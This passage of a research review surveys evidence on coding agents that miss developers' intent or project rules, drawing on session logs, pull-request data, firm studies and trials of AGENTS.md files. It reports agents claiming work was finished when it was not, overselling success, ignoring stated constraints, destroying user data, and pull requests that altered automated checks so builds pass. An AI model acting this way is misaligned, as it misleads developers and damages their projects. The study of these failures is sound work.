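| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a malformed or misdirected command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The first row covers constraints that developers stated in the conversation, such as a request to reuse an existing to-do list. These are closer to instructions than to the conventions a maintainer enforces, so the 38% can't be compared with the rates at which benchmark patches broke project rules. Most of these projects probably had few maintainer-enforced conventions. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied an earlier collection of the same editor logs and found that 67% of the repositories had a single contributor and the median repository had 15 commits.

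A small misunderstanding can lead to several kinds of failure. One developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the slides' proportions, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. Another developer asked the agent to check fully that a feature was finished and working. The agent replied that all ten tasks were complete, but in the next message the developer reported a crash caused by a missing database column. More than a quarter of the agents' inaccurate reports also involved a violated constraint, typically because the agent said it had met a condition when it hadn't.

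### What the logs reveal about causes

In the pagination case, the developer asked only "could we paginate?" and the agent built infinite scroll. When the developer then asked how to get to the next page, the agent answered that there was no need to navigate manually. GPT-5.4 classified the cause of the misreading as an underspecified instruction, as it did for 44% of the cases of misread intent.

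The next table gives the causes for all forms combined. Its last column roughly matches them to the four points where a requirement can be lost.

| Cause | Share of breakdowns | Where the requirement was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to follow a clear instruction | 36.49% | In view but not followed |
| Impossible to tell from the log | 26.85% | Unknown |
| Underspecified request | 15.36% | Never written |
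| Acted before looking at enough of the project | 11.11% | Written but not read |
| Went beyond the request | 9.47% | No clear match |
| Lost earlier context | 4.30% | Read but later dropped |
| Followed a default over a stated preference | 2.44% | In view but not followed |

GPT-5.4 labeled 74% of violated constraints as failures to follow a clear instruction, which suggests that vague wording was rarely the problem. But the label doesn't explain why the agents disobeyed. GPT-5.4 was instructed to use it when an agent disobeyed a clear instruction and no more specific cause was apparent, which is almost the definition of a violated constraint.

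Learned defaults accounted for only 5% of violated constraints. In one such violation, an agent added checks for unusual cases to a script that the developer wanted kept minimal, although the data had already been validated. GPT-5.4 could identify a default only when the agent's behaviour looked like a familiar habit, so the true share could be higher.

Lost context may also be more common than 4.3%. A log can show that an agent contradicted an earlier instruction, but not whether that instruction was still in its prompt. Some apparent disobedience could therefore result from compaction, which dropped 19% of users' constraints in the sessions Salle and colleagues examined.

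The cause labels are among the least reliable in the study. On 100 breakdowns, GPT-5.4's labels matched the experts' final verdict 72% of the time for cause and 84% for form. The two experts initially agreed on the cause in only 65% of cases. The large gap between disobeyed instructions and underspecified requests probably reflects a real difference in the logs, but another labeller could easily rank the smaller causes differently.

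### Damage and repair

In 90.5% of breakdowns, the developer lost only time or trust. In another 8.4%, the agent damaged something that was easy to restore. Only 11 cases (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse. These labels are rough, since GPT-5.4's severity ratings matched the experts' 64% of the time.

In one of the 11 cases, a developer wanted users to be able to log in without a password. The agent's changes to the cloud configuration destroyed existing user data, and its next attempt would have deleted the user accounts again. GPT-5.4 classed this as a violated constraint caused by a failure to follow instructions, yet it also wrote that the agent should have *inferred* the constraint. So it can be hard to distinguish breaking an instruction from missing an intention, even in a case the researchers present as typical.

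The logs show a fix for only 9% of breakdowns, partly because developers rarely write to confirm that something now works. Of those fixes, 91% followed a complaint and 3% came from the agent on its own. A mistake that the agent catches before the developer objects usually doesn't meet the definition of a breakdown, so the 3% figure isn't evidence that agents rarely correct themselves.

A session was also more likely to have a breakdown if the previous session in the same repository had one (52%, compared with 34% if it had none). Problems that carried over could explain some of this, but so could differences in how hard the projects are and how much the developers complain.

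### Editor and command-line sessions

Violated constraints made up half of the breakdowns in command-line sessions and a third in editor sessions. But editor sessions had more breakdowns overall, with 13.2 per 100 developer messages compared with 5.1. Combining the two figures gives a rough rate for violated constraints alone:

```
editor:        13.2 × 32.26% = 4.3 per 100 messages
command line:   5.1 × 49.49% = 2.5 per 100 messages
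```

Command-line agents violated constraints less often per message, even though constraint violations made up a larger share of their breakdowns. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean they follow constraints better. A single message to a command-line agent often starts a much bigger job, and the sessions are longer, so a whole session may still contain more violations.

Faulty code had a much smaller share in command-line sessions (8% compared with 23%), as did underspecified requests (11% compared with 18%). When command-line agents caused damage, it more often affected something beyond the code, such as a live website or the project's version history. The two groups used different agents for different kinds of work, so the interface may explain little of these differences. The main differences still held when Tang and colleagues compared only sessions from the same logging tool.

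### Falling rates and rising shares

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the fitted trend in the overall breakdown rate fell by about 12 breakdowns per 100 messages, a large drop compared with the editor average of 13.2. Better models are a likely reason, but command-line sessions, which have a lower rate per message, also became more common. The paper checks the trends in the forms of breakdown separately for editor and command-line sessions, but doesn't report the same check for the overall rate.

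Over the same period, violated constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of breakdowns, while the share from faulty code and wrong diagnoses shrank. A type of breakdown can make up a larger share even as it becomes less frequent. For example, if total breakdowns fell from 10 to 5 per 100 messages and violated constraints fell from 3 to 2, the share of violated constraints would rise from 30% to 40%.

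The increase in the share of violated constraints was statistically significant in both kinds of session. The increase in inaccurate self-reports was significant only when the researchers combined the two kinds. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code more than following instructions or reporting honestly, because tests can measure working code more easily. That explanation would fit the retraining experiments, but the logs aren't enough to confirm it. The share of violated constraints may also have grown because developers started giving agents more rules.

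### How much agent-written code survives

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers the code as well as the conversations. Its sessions come from developers who installed Entire, a tool that links each session to the resulting commits. The breakdown study drew 5,785 of its sessions from an early release. By September 2026, the dataset had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories.

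To measure how much of the agents' code survived, the researchers replayed every edit in order, marked the lines that an agent had written, and compared them with the committed files. Of the lines written by agents, 59.4% ended up in a commit. Users deleted about 30% before committing, and the agent itself rewrote most of the other lines that were not committed. The survival rate was only 44.3% in the April release. The increase since then may come from better agents, but the number of repositories also more than tripled, and the mix of agents changed.

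Users may delete a line because it belonged to an experiment or a temporary test, not because it was misaligned, and they may commit a line that isn't what they wanted. When agents wrote nearly all of the committed code, 65% of their lines were kept, compared with 56% when people and agents both contributed. The agents may have done better work when they wrote nearly all of the code, or the users may have checked less of it.

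A less careful check could miss security flaws. Code with such a flaw can do what the user asked while breaking a requirement that nobody thought to state. An automated scanner found 0.47 new potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in commits written almost entirely by agents, and 0.12 in commits written by people. These warnings are not confirmed flaws, and a third of them came from a single rule about how projects refer to outside components in their automated workflows.

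### How often users push back

In the Claude Code sessions, 50.2% of user prompts involved an interruption or pushback against the agent. Most of this was pushback after the agent had finished a turn, and interruptions accounted for 4.5 percentage points. In one case, a user asked the agent to update a README file, but it started running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

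Baumann and colleagues count new information and changes of direction as pushback, so the 50% figure includes turns where the agent did nothing wrong and the user simply had a better idea. A small Qwen model labelled the messages, and it agreed with people on whether a message contained any pushback in 79 of 100 test messages. The true rate could differ widely from 50%.

The definition matters at least as much. Tang and colleagues counted only about 5 breakdowns per 100 messages in command-line sessions, mostly from an earlier release of the same dataset. They counted a breakdown only if there was evidence that a failure had held up the developer's work, and they could count several complaints as one breakdown. Estimates of agents' false progress reports vary in the same way. Tang and colleagues' counts imply about 18 per 100 sessions, while Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis in which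 Transluce, an AI research organisation, found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

Pushback may also depend on the developer and how they work. *Between the Commits* (2026) studied a codebase written entirely by AI through a command-line agent. Only 1.8% of the developer's instructions reported a failure, and corrections were also much rarer than in the editor chats. A single codebase can't show what is typical, but these results are a reason not to treat 50% as a general rate.

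Claude Code stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns. The better models in controlled tests asked far more often, but those tests used deliberately vague requests, and many real messages don't need a question.

Users often stepped in at the planning stage, though, when they can correct a misreading before the agent writes any code. Claude Code can submit a plan for approval before editing anything. These submissions made up 0.1% of all tool calls but were the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns.

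### Who is missing from the logs

Both collections come from people who chose to record and publish their sessions. Private company projects are absent, and about 16% of the SWE-chat sessions come from Entire's own repository. Failed sessions are also less likely to appear, because the tool attaches a session to a commit, and a developer who throws away the agent's work may not make one.

The absence of abandoned sessions could make the agents look more successful than they were. A model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would be 59 if a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned and left out of the data, and each of those scored zero. *AgentLogs* (2026) criticises SWE-chat for the same bias and offers hundreds of thousands of logs from GitHub's cloud agents instead.

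### Turning recorded users into simulated ones

A log shows how one agent behaved, and another agent might have acted differently, so researchers can't simply send the recorded messages to a new agent. For example, a developer's complaint that the first agent committed its changes too early would not apply to an agent that waited.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, address this by having a model play the user. They give the model what the recorded user wanted and when that user stepped in, and after each of the new agent's turns it either sends a message or stays silent. The researchers selected the benchmark's 109 tasks from 11,260 sessions because the project could be restored and the result checked.

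Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 63% of its runs counted as successful and an average correction score of 1.38 per run, where an explicit correction adds 1 and a gentle hint adds 0.2. Even so, it usually needed correcting. MiniMax-2.7 did worst, with 40% of its runs counted as successful and an average correction score of 2.17. Across the seven models, success rate and average correction score had a correlation of −0.92, partly because an agent that makes more mistakes gives the simulated user more to correct.

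Four people who compared simulated users with real ones mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, which is close to guessing. However, it is harder for a simulated user to object at the right moment than to sound like a person.

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) test this second ability in *SWE-WhatIf*. Their simulator works from a list of things the user wanted, each with criteria for accepting it and conditions for raising it. For example, it should object to an early commit only if the new agent commits early. On 89 recorded sessions, they ran one agent told to repeat the actions that had annoyed the real user and another told to avoid them. They scored each agent on how much of the work it completed and how many messages it needed from the user.

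With a good simulator, the considerate agent should usually win. It won 66% of the comparisons with the SWE-WhatIf simulator and 56% with the SWE-Together simulator. A rate of 50% would mean the simulator made no difference. In 96% of its runs, the SWE-Together simulator let the agent carry on at some point where the real user had stepped in. The SWE-WhatIf simulator rarely did this, but in about half of its runs it asked for work the real user never requested.

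Kim and colleagues also used their simulator to compare five recent models on 58 tasks. GPT-6 Sol ranked first and Claude Opus 5.5 third when the opening request was detailed, but they swapped places when it was brief. This suggests that a ranking based on complete task descriptions may not hold for people who explain what they want as they go. However, each model attempted each task only once, so small differences in rank could be due to chance.

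In a separate study, 16 developers watched simulated versions of themselves work with different agents. They marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. Some found their simulated version too formal or too stubborn. The simulated users also ignore anything the real user had no occasion to react to. For example, if a new agent fills the code with needless comments and the recorded agent didn't, the simulated user won't object.

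## Pull-request records, company data and maintainers' accounts

Session logs record how the developer who ran the agent reacted to its work. Once that developer opens a pull request, other people, who often know the project better, also judge the code. Public records show whether they merged the change and, if not, sometimes why. Company data cover more ordinary work but consist mostly of counts, such as pull requests opened, tickets closed and changes requested. None of these records label misaligned code, so interpreting them requires considering what else could have produced the same numbers.

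### Why agents' pull requests go unmerged

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to fairly popular GitHub projects. The projects merged 71% of them. The merge rate was highest for documentation (84%) and lowest for performance improvements (55%). *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) examined the 8,106 bug fixes from the same collection. Projects merged 65% of these, closed 26% without merging and left 9% open. The collection dates from 2025, so the agents are older ones.

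Both teams then read a sample of rejected pull requests and recorded one main reason for each. This table regroups their categories:

| Main reason | All kinds of task (562) | Bug fixes (326) |
|---|---|---|
| No real review, inactivity or no stated reason | 41% | 23% |
| Duplicate, or overtaken by other work | 25% | 30% |
| Failed tests, builds or deployment | 18% | 23% |
| Incorrect or incomplete | 6% | 15% |
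| Unwanted, or against instructions or project rules | 8% | 5% |
| Other | 2% | 3% |

The row for unwanted changes has the clearest examples of code that missed the user's intent or the project's rules. In Ehsani and colleagues' data, this row combines features the project didn't want, misread tasks, edits that ignored a reviewer's instructions, and problems with licences or branches. In Alam and colleagues' data on bug fixes, it covers changes that maintainers rejected even after the agent had responded to their feedback. Alam and colleagues count 16 of these in their text, but their breakdown by agent adds up to 30, so the true share could be 9%.

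These shares are small partly because most pull requests were rejected either because nobody reviewed the change or because somebody else had already solved the problem, which reveals little about the code. Without those cases, misfit accounts for about a quarter of the remaining rejections in Ehsani and colleagues' sample and a tenth in the bug-fix sample. Other rows probably include some misfit too. Ehsani and colleagues' "incorrect" category includes code that solves the wrong problem, and a project's automatic checks can enforce its style rules as well as run its tests. A maintainer who closes a pull request without comment may also have disliked the design.

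The share of closures counted as unexplained depends heavily on the researchers' method. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found no explanation for 64% of rejected agent pull requests, while *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) puts the figure at 33%. Alam and colleagues left only 4% without a reason, partly because they followed links to see whether another change had fixed the bug and partly because they counted inactivity separately.

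Some failures have nothing to do with how well the agent understood the task. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 23 rejections to problems with the agent's provider, such as Copilot reaching its usage limit. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) describes other changes that failed because the agent couldn't access private data or a separate repository that it needed.

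A merge doesn't prove that the code does what the user intended or follows the project's rules. The person merging may be the one who ran the agent, or a reviewer may have repaired the code first. Projects merged 83% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 43% of those from GitHub Copilot, but this doesn't show that Codex wrote better code. Merge rates would differ even for identical code if users of one tool checked its work before opening a pull request and users of the other opened one when the work began.

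By a rough calculation from Ehsani and colleagues' figures, only about 2% of all the agents' pull requests were explicitly rejected for misfit. METR's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, for all reasons combined. They had to judge every patch, whereas public records include a complaint only if somebody looks closely and writes it down.

Comparisons with human contributors give mixed results. Earlier studies summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's, and that pull requests made with Claude Code did worse than the same developers' other work in the same projects. But Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article, cites GitHub data from September 2026 in which developers merged about 90% of agent-involved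 pull requests within two weeks, compared with 86% of others. Agents may have improved, or they may work more often in their users' own repositories.

### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

"AI slop" is a common name for low-value AI-generated work that people produce quickly and in bulk. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests with "slop" or a similar term in the title or a label. After they removed false matches, 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects remained. The projects closed 98% of them without merging, half of those within about six hours. The number opened each month rose from 13 in September 2025 to 335 in July 2026.

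The rise could come from more AI-written pull requests, from worse ones, or from the spread of the word "slop" as a label. The rejection rate doesn't measure how good AI contributions are in general, because a pull request entered the sample only after a maintainer condemned it. Also, 42% of the sample came from two projects, Click and Hugging Face's Transformers.

The maintainers' comments are more useful. Raskin and colleagues sorted them by reason, allowing several per pull request. The most common reason was a breach of the project's AI policy (141 pull requests). In 122 cases the change made no sense to the maintainer, and in 117 the only stated reason was that the change looked AI-generated. Maintainers saw no value in 92 changes, cited other contribution guidelines for 88, and judged that 64 would not fix the underlying problem. Forty-six changes guarded against faults that could not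 occur or added features that nobody had discussed.

A change that "corrects" behaviour the developers intended is misaligned code in the full sense, because it can run perfectly and still be unwelcome. Breaking a ban on AI is different, because the same code might be acceptable if a person had written it by hand. In a few cases the pull request changed or removed the project's automatic checks so that the build would pass, which is closer to cheating.

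Two thirds of the pull requests linked to an issue, so most of them addressed a problem on record. But maintainers closed 15 because the issue belonged to another contributor or because people were still debating what to do about it. An agent that reads only the issue's description could easily miss that debate.

Raskin and colleagues also state that maintainers gave no reason for most of the pull requests, but their table lists only 439 without a reason, about a quarter. The two largest projects account for 339 of these. The table may be incomplete, because one pull request could have several reasons, yet the entries add up to slightly fewer than the number of pull requests.

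### Firms that wrote more code without finishing more work

Open-source maintainers deal with many strangers, whereas a company's reviewers mostly know who wrote the code and why. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks engineering teams' work. Its August version covers about 300 million events, such as code changes, tickets and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026.

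The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare the change at an adopting firm with the change at firms that adopted later or not at all. Suppose monthly pull requests per engineer rise from 10 to 14 at a firm that adopts agents, and from 10 to 12 at the comparison firms over the same months. The estimated effect is then 4 − 2 = 2 extra pull requests per engineer per month. The method assumes that without the agents, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

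After firms adopted coding agents, engineers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. The number of resolved tickets in Jira, an issue tracker, did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. In this data, a ticket counts as resolved once the code is in use. Chen and Stratton also predicted how long an engineer would need for each ticket, to check whether tickets had come to represent more work, and found no change.

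Much of the extra code seems to have been delayed in review. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), another AI-generated article, requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled while the size of pull requests stayed flat. Longer pull requests would give reviewers more to object to, so the flat size makes it more likely that the drafts were worse.

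The same article mentions another possible explanation, that firms introduced stricter approval rules after outages. Comparing firms removes the effect of any trend they all share, but not of a rule that a firm brought in around the time it adopted agents. Under such a rule, reviewers would have sent back code that they used to let through. Developers may also have stopped reading their own drafts as carefully before submitting them. Even if the drafts did get worse, the count doesn't separate crashes from misread tickets or second paging components, so it is consistent with more misaligned code but doesn't measure it.

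Jellyfish said an early version of the research, covering 500 companies, showed no apparent loss of code quality. The emphasis on review came later, as the data grew. Chen and Stratton updated the paper again in November 2026, with data through August from 655 companies. In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) still treats review as the constraint.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar gap. Coding activity rose by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not. They attribute the gap to steps that still depend on people. Those steps could include dealing with misaligned code, but they also include plenty of work that would take time even if all the code were right.

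### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The paper compared developers before and after they started using AI, and its preferred estimate is that AI use raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase happened among all developers at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much of it was due to AI.

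Over the whole period, the share of pull requests that projects merged slipped only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, meaning changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly. Review changed much more:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
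| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These results conflict less with Chen and Stratton's than they seem to, because both studies found more pull requests, and He and colleagues had no ticket data to show whether twice as many pull requests finished twice as much work. The company in He and colleagues' study was also unusually well placed to benefit, with no limit on AI spending and many new repositories. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but the estimate for older ones was 12% and not statistically significant. Older code may hold more unwritten constraints, which could explain the smaller estimate, but the older repositories also used older technology, so their age may not be the reason.

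Reviewers in the two settings also responded differently to the extra code. On average, those at Chen and Stratton's firms asked for more changes, while at He and colleagues' company more of the code reached the product without comment. Misaligned code would add to the number of requested changes at a firm where people still read closely, but might go unrecorded if they don't.

Some evidence suggests that AI-labelled pull requests didn't create hidden rework at the company. They drew about 9% more human comments than other work by the same developers but didn't go through more rounds of revision. In the two weeks after one was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He and colleagues call the bug-fix check suggestive because they couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files.

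### Why reverts are a weak measure of fit

He et al. found that AI-labelled pull requests were about 6 percentage points less likely to be reverts of earlier changes. This finding reflects what developers used AI for. It doesn't show how long AI-written code lasted, because the study didn't track whether somebody later undid each AI-written change.

The share of reverts can also fall while their number grows. For a developer with the AI use typical of April 2026, the estimates imply:

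```
revert pull requests:     × 1.4
all pull requests:        × 1.8
share that are reverts:   1.4 / 1.8 = × 0.78
```

Developers would be undoing 40% more changes, yet the share would drop by 22%.

Even a perfect count of reverts would miss most code that runs but doesn't fit the request or the project. People revert a change when it visibly breaks something and undoing it is easier than repairing it. Django's maintainers reverted the `distinct()` fix because it made queries crash. A redundant paging component doesn't crash, so somebody is more likely to remove it months later while tidying the code, or to leave it in place. The flat revert rate is decent evidence against a large rise in serious breakages at this company, but it is hardly evidence about fit.

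Developers may also repair faulty changes instead of reverting them. Jellyfish found that bug tickets accounted for 9.5% of pull requests at the companies that used AI most, compared with a baseline of 7.5%, without a comparable rise in reverts. At He and colleagues' company, bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests overall. AI may be causing more bugs or helping teams clear old ones, and neither dataset can distinguish between these explanations.

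A reviewer has to understand code to notice that it works but doesn't fit the user's intent or the project's rules. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Nearly half (47%) said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written, and 14% had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. The results show that misaligned code could easily get through review, but not how much does, because the survey didn't include a question about how often the code was nearly right.

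### Two maintainers' accounts

Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a program for running database queries. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026), Lamb complains that much AI-generated code is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, solves a problem nobody has, or treats a symptom and leaves the cause. For example, several contributors had each added a special case to make one kind of nested query work. Each patch led to new bugs that produced wrong results, so the maintainers stopped accepting such patches and began designing a general solution.

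Lamb also reports that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, and that one account opened 12 in under three hours. That volume would overwhelm reviewers even if every change were good, so it is a separate problem from code that misses its purpose. Lamb adds in a footnote that all three faults are common in human-written pull requests too, so the post isn't evidence that an AI-written change is more likely to have them.

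Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal windows, is much happier with AI contributions. *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) estimates that about 80% of the project's pull requests now involve AI. Early AI fixes were often wrong or superficial, but over the past year they have become "in the right ballpark". De Icaza is grateful to receive detailed patches where users once sent only bug reports. He runs AI reviewers on each patch before reading it closely, and the reviewers regularly find design flaws and side effects.

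De Icaza had the opposite experience as a contributor. The Godot game engine project rejected a small bug fix because its author had disclosed using AI, although de Icaza's team had already tested the fix in production. In a pull-request dataset, the rejection would look like another failed AI contribution.

The two maintainers agree more about the code than their tone suggests. De Icaza also finds that agents often take the shortest path to a passing test without considering the rest of the library. The bigger difference may be in who sends the patches. De Icaza assumes that each one comes from a user who hit a real problem, while Lamb suspects that most new ones come from short prompts with little human review. *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026) reports that many new patches arrive with long descriptions of the code but little about the problem it should solve.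 Lamb now gives priority to people who use the software, because they can tell which changes are useful and whether the agent's code does what they need.

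## Trials of instruction files kept in the repository

Reviewers who keep finding the same faults in agents' patches can write the correction once, in an instruction file that the harness adds to the prompt of every session. This should help when a requirement was never written down, or when it was in a guide that the agent didn't open. It may help less when agents break a rule that is already in their context. Some researchers have studied whether these files help agents pass tests, and others whether they help agents follow more of a project's rules, and their results seem to conflict.

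### How the file reaches the model

The two usual file names are AGENTS.md, an open format that many coding agents read, and CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads. Codex assembles its instructions once per run, as OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes:

1. It reads the developer's personal file, which applies to every project.
2. It starts at the project's root folder and works down to the folder where the developer launched it, taking at most one file from each.
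3. It joins the files in that order and stops adding them when their combined size reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default.

A large project can have many of these files. OpenAI's main repository has 88, according to the AGENTS.md website. The website's rule is that the file nearest to the code takes precedence. In Codex, this works only because the nearer file comes later in the prompt. The harness doesn't delete the overridden rule, so the model sees both and has to choose the later one. Because of the size limit, a very long root file may also leave no room for the more specific files that should override it.

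Claude Code also joins its instruction files from the root down, and it loads a subfolder's file when the model opens something in that folder. It adds the text as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic describes the text as context that Claude tries to follow but is not guaranteed to. If two files conflict, Claude may follow either one. After compaction, Claude Code rereads the root file from disk.

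By default, Claude Code ignores AGENTS.md if it finds a CLAUDE.md or a private CLAUDE.local.md in the working folder or above it. In a project that relies on AGENTS.md, a developer who adds personal notes in CLAUDE.local.md can therefore stop Claude Code from reading the project's rules without noticing.

### What projects write in them

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) covers 22,854 active GitHub projects with at least 1,000 stars, checked in October 2026. Of these, 26% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the root folder, as did 60% of the 89 most-starred projects. When a project had both files, one usually pointed to the other. But 598 projects, about a tenth of those with any such file, kept separate content in each, so developers using different agents on the same project may be working under different rules.

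The median project had 818 words of instructions. On average, 53% of the statements were rules, 30% described the project and 18% were references such as commands and links. About three quarters of projects had rules on code conventions, and nearly as many had rules on building the software. Some rules address problems covered in earlier sections. For example, 4.9% of the files with rules on writing tests forbid weakening a test to make it pass.

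Language models sorted the statements. They agreed with Zarzycki's own labels 82% to 83% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description, but only 43% to 50% of the time on its subject area, so the shares for particular topics are rough.

Seventy-four percent of the instructions came without a reason. Naur thought that having a program's theory included knowing why the program is the way it is. A reason could also help an agent decide whether a rule covers an unusual case, but nobody has yet shown that adding reasons to these files changes what agents do.

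Here is a short invented file for the online shop from the earlier examples:

```markdown
# AGENTS.md

This is an online shop. The code for orders is in shop/orders/.

- Remove duplicates from lists with unique(), never with dict.fromkeys().
- If an existing component does nearly the same job, extend it
  instead of writing another.
```

A program can check most of the first rule by searching the added lines for `dict.fromkeys(`. The search would miss an agent that wrote its own loop, and it would wrongly flag code that uses the function for something else. Checking the second rule takes judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as nearly the same job. An agent that writes a second paging component may have read the rule and concluded that its case was different.

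### Do agents pass more tests with a file?

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, February 2026) compared runs with no instruction file, a model-written file and one written by the project's developers. The tests used 300 SWE-bench tasks from projects without developer-written files and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular projects that had them. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with two GPT models and Qwen Code with a small Qwen model. Each tool's own command generated the model-written files.

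| File | Tasks | Average change in pass rate | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | SWE-bench | −0.5% | +20% |
| Written by a model | New tasks | −2% | +23% |
| Written by developers | New tasks | +2.4% | +19% |

None of the changes in pass rate was statistically significant. Developer-written files did significantly better than model-written ones, so who writes the file may matter, but a gain of 2.4% could easily be due to chance. The paper gives 19% as the largest cost increase from developer-written files, but by its own cost figures, 19% is the average. GPT-5.2's costs rose by about 42%, from $0.38 to $0.54 per task.

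The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. Projects that mention uv are also more likely to need it, so this contrast overstates the file's effect. But when the same agents were given a file, they also ran more tests and searched and read more of the code than they did without one. That extra work helps explain the higher cost.

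Descriptions of the project's layout, like the first line of the invented file, seemed to help little. Agents given an overview didn't reach the files they had to change any sooner. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, partly because it searched for the instruction file and read it, sometimes several times, even though the text was already in its prompt.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller trial, run in July with newer models. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, with three attempts at each task under every condition. The tasks came from three Python projects. In one condition the prompt included the whole AGENTS.md file, and in another the agent could look things up in a set of topic pages.

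| Agent | No guidance | Whole file in the prompt | Topic pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53% | 56% | 56% |
| Codex | 59% | 57% | 53% |

These differences are small, but the trial could have missed a large effect. In Khatri's simulation, it had a 57% chance of detecting a true gain of 30 percentage points and a 13% chance of detecting a gain of 15. Detecting a 10-point gain reliably would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri also writes that the effect is smaller than 10 to 15 points, but acknowledges that the trial doesn't establish this limit. That range describes the differences in this sample.

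Khatri read the failed attempts that had come closest to passing and found mistakes that the project's file couldn't have prevented. In one task, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. Repeating two of these tasks with the real AGENTS.md in the prompt never turned a consistent failure into a pass. These are only a handful of cases, but pass rates may have stayed flat because a list of the project's conventions doesn't help an agent work out difficult logic.

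### Do real commits follow the rules?

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, left pass rates aside and looked for each instruction's effect in real work. They matched 621 versions of instruction files to 6,541 commits that agents had made in 268 projects while those versions were in force. Most of the instructions dropped out before anyone could check them:

| Instructions that | Number left |
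|---|---|
| a model extracted from the files | 14,902 |
| are also stated directly | 10,324 |
| also describe something an agent can do | 8,726 |
| also leave evidence in the changed files | 6,552 |
| also have an accepted checking program | 4,123 |
| also applied to at least one commit | 2,053 |

At most 44% of the instructions could be verified from a commit. The true share is probably lower, because only 28% qualified in a sample that a person checked. For example, "Run the linter" clearly tells the agent to use a tool that looks for style faults, but the finished files don't show whether the agent ran it.

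A model wrote ten candidate checking programs for each instruction, along with ten pairs of made-up commits. In each pair, one commit followed the instruction and the other broke it. The researchers accepted a program if it handled at least two pairs correctly and another candidate largely agreed with it.

Agents followed 54% of the 2,053 instructions in every commit where they applied, 37% in none, and 8% in only some. Part of this split arises because a quarter of the instructions applied to a single commit, so they could only be followed always or never. But among instructions that applied to at least five commits, 86% were always or never followed.

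Faulty checks could also produce such a split. When a person compared 94 of the accepted programs with their instructions, only 71% were faithful. The most common fault was treating an example from the file as a requirement, such as a file name the developers had used only as an illustration. A program with this fault could fail every commit, so some of the 37% are probably errors in the checks. Other programs reported compliance whenever they found nothing to examine. Voria and colleagues filtered out commits that touched no relevant type of file, but some of these empty passes may remain.

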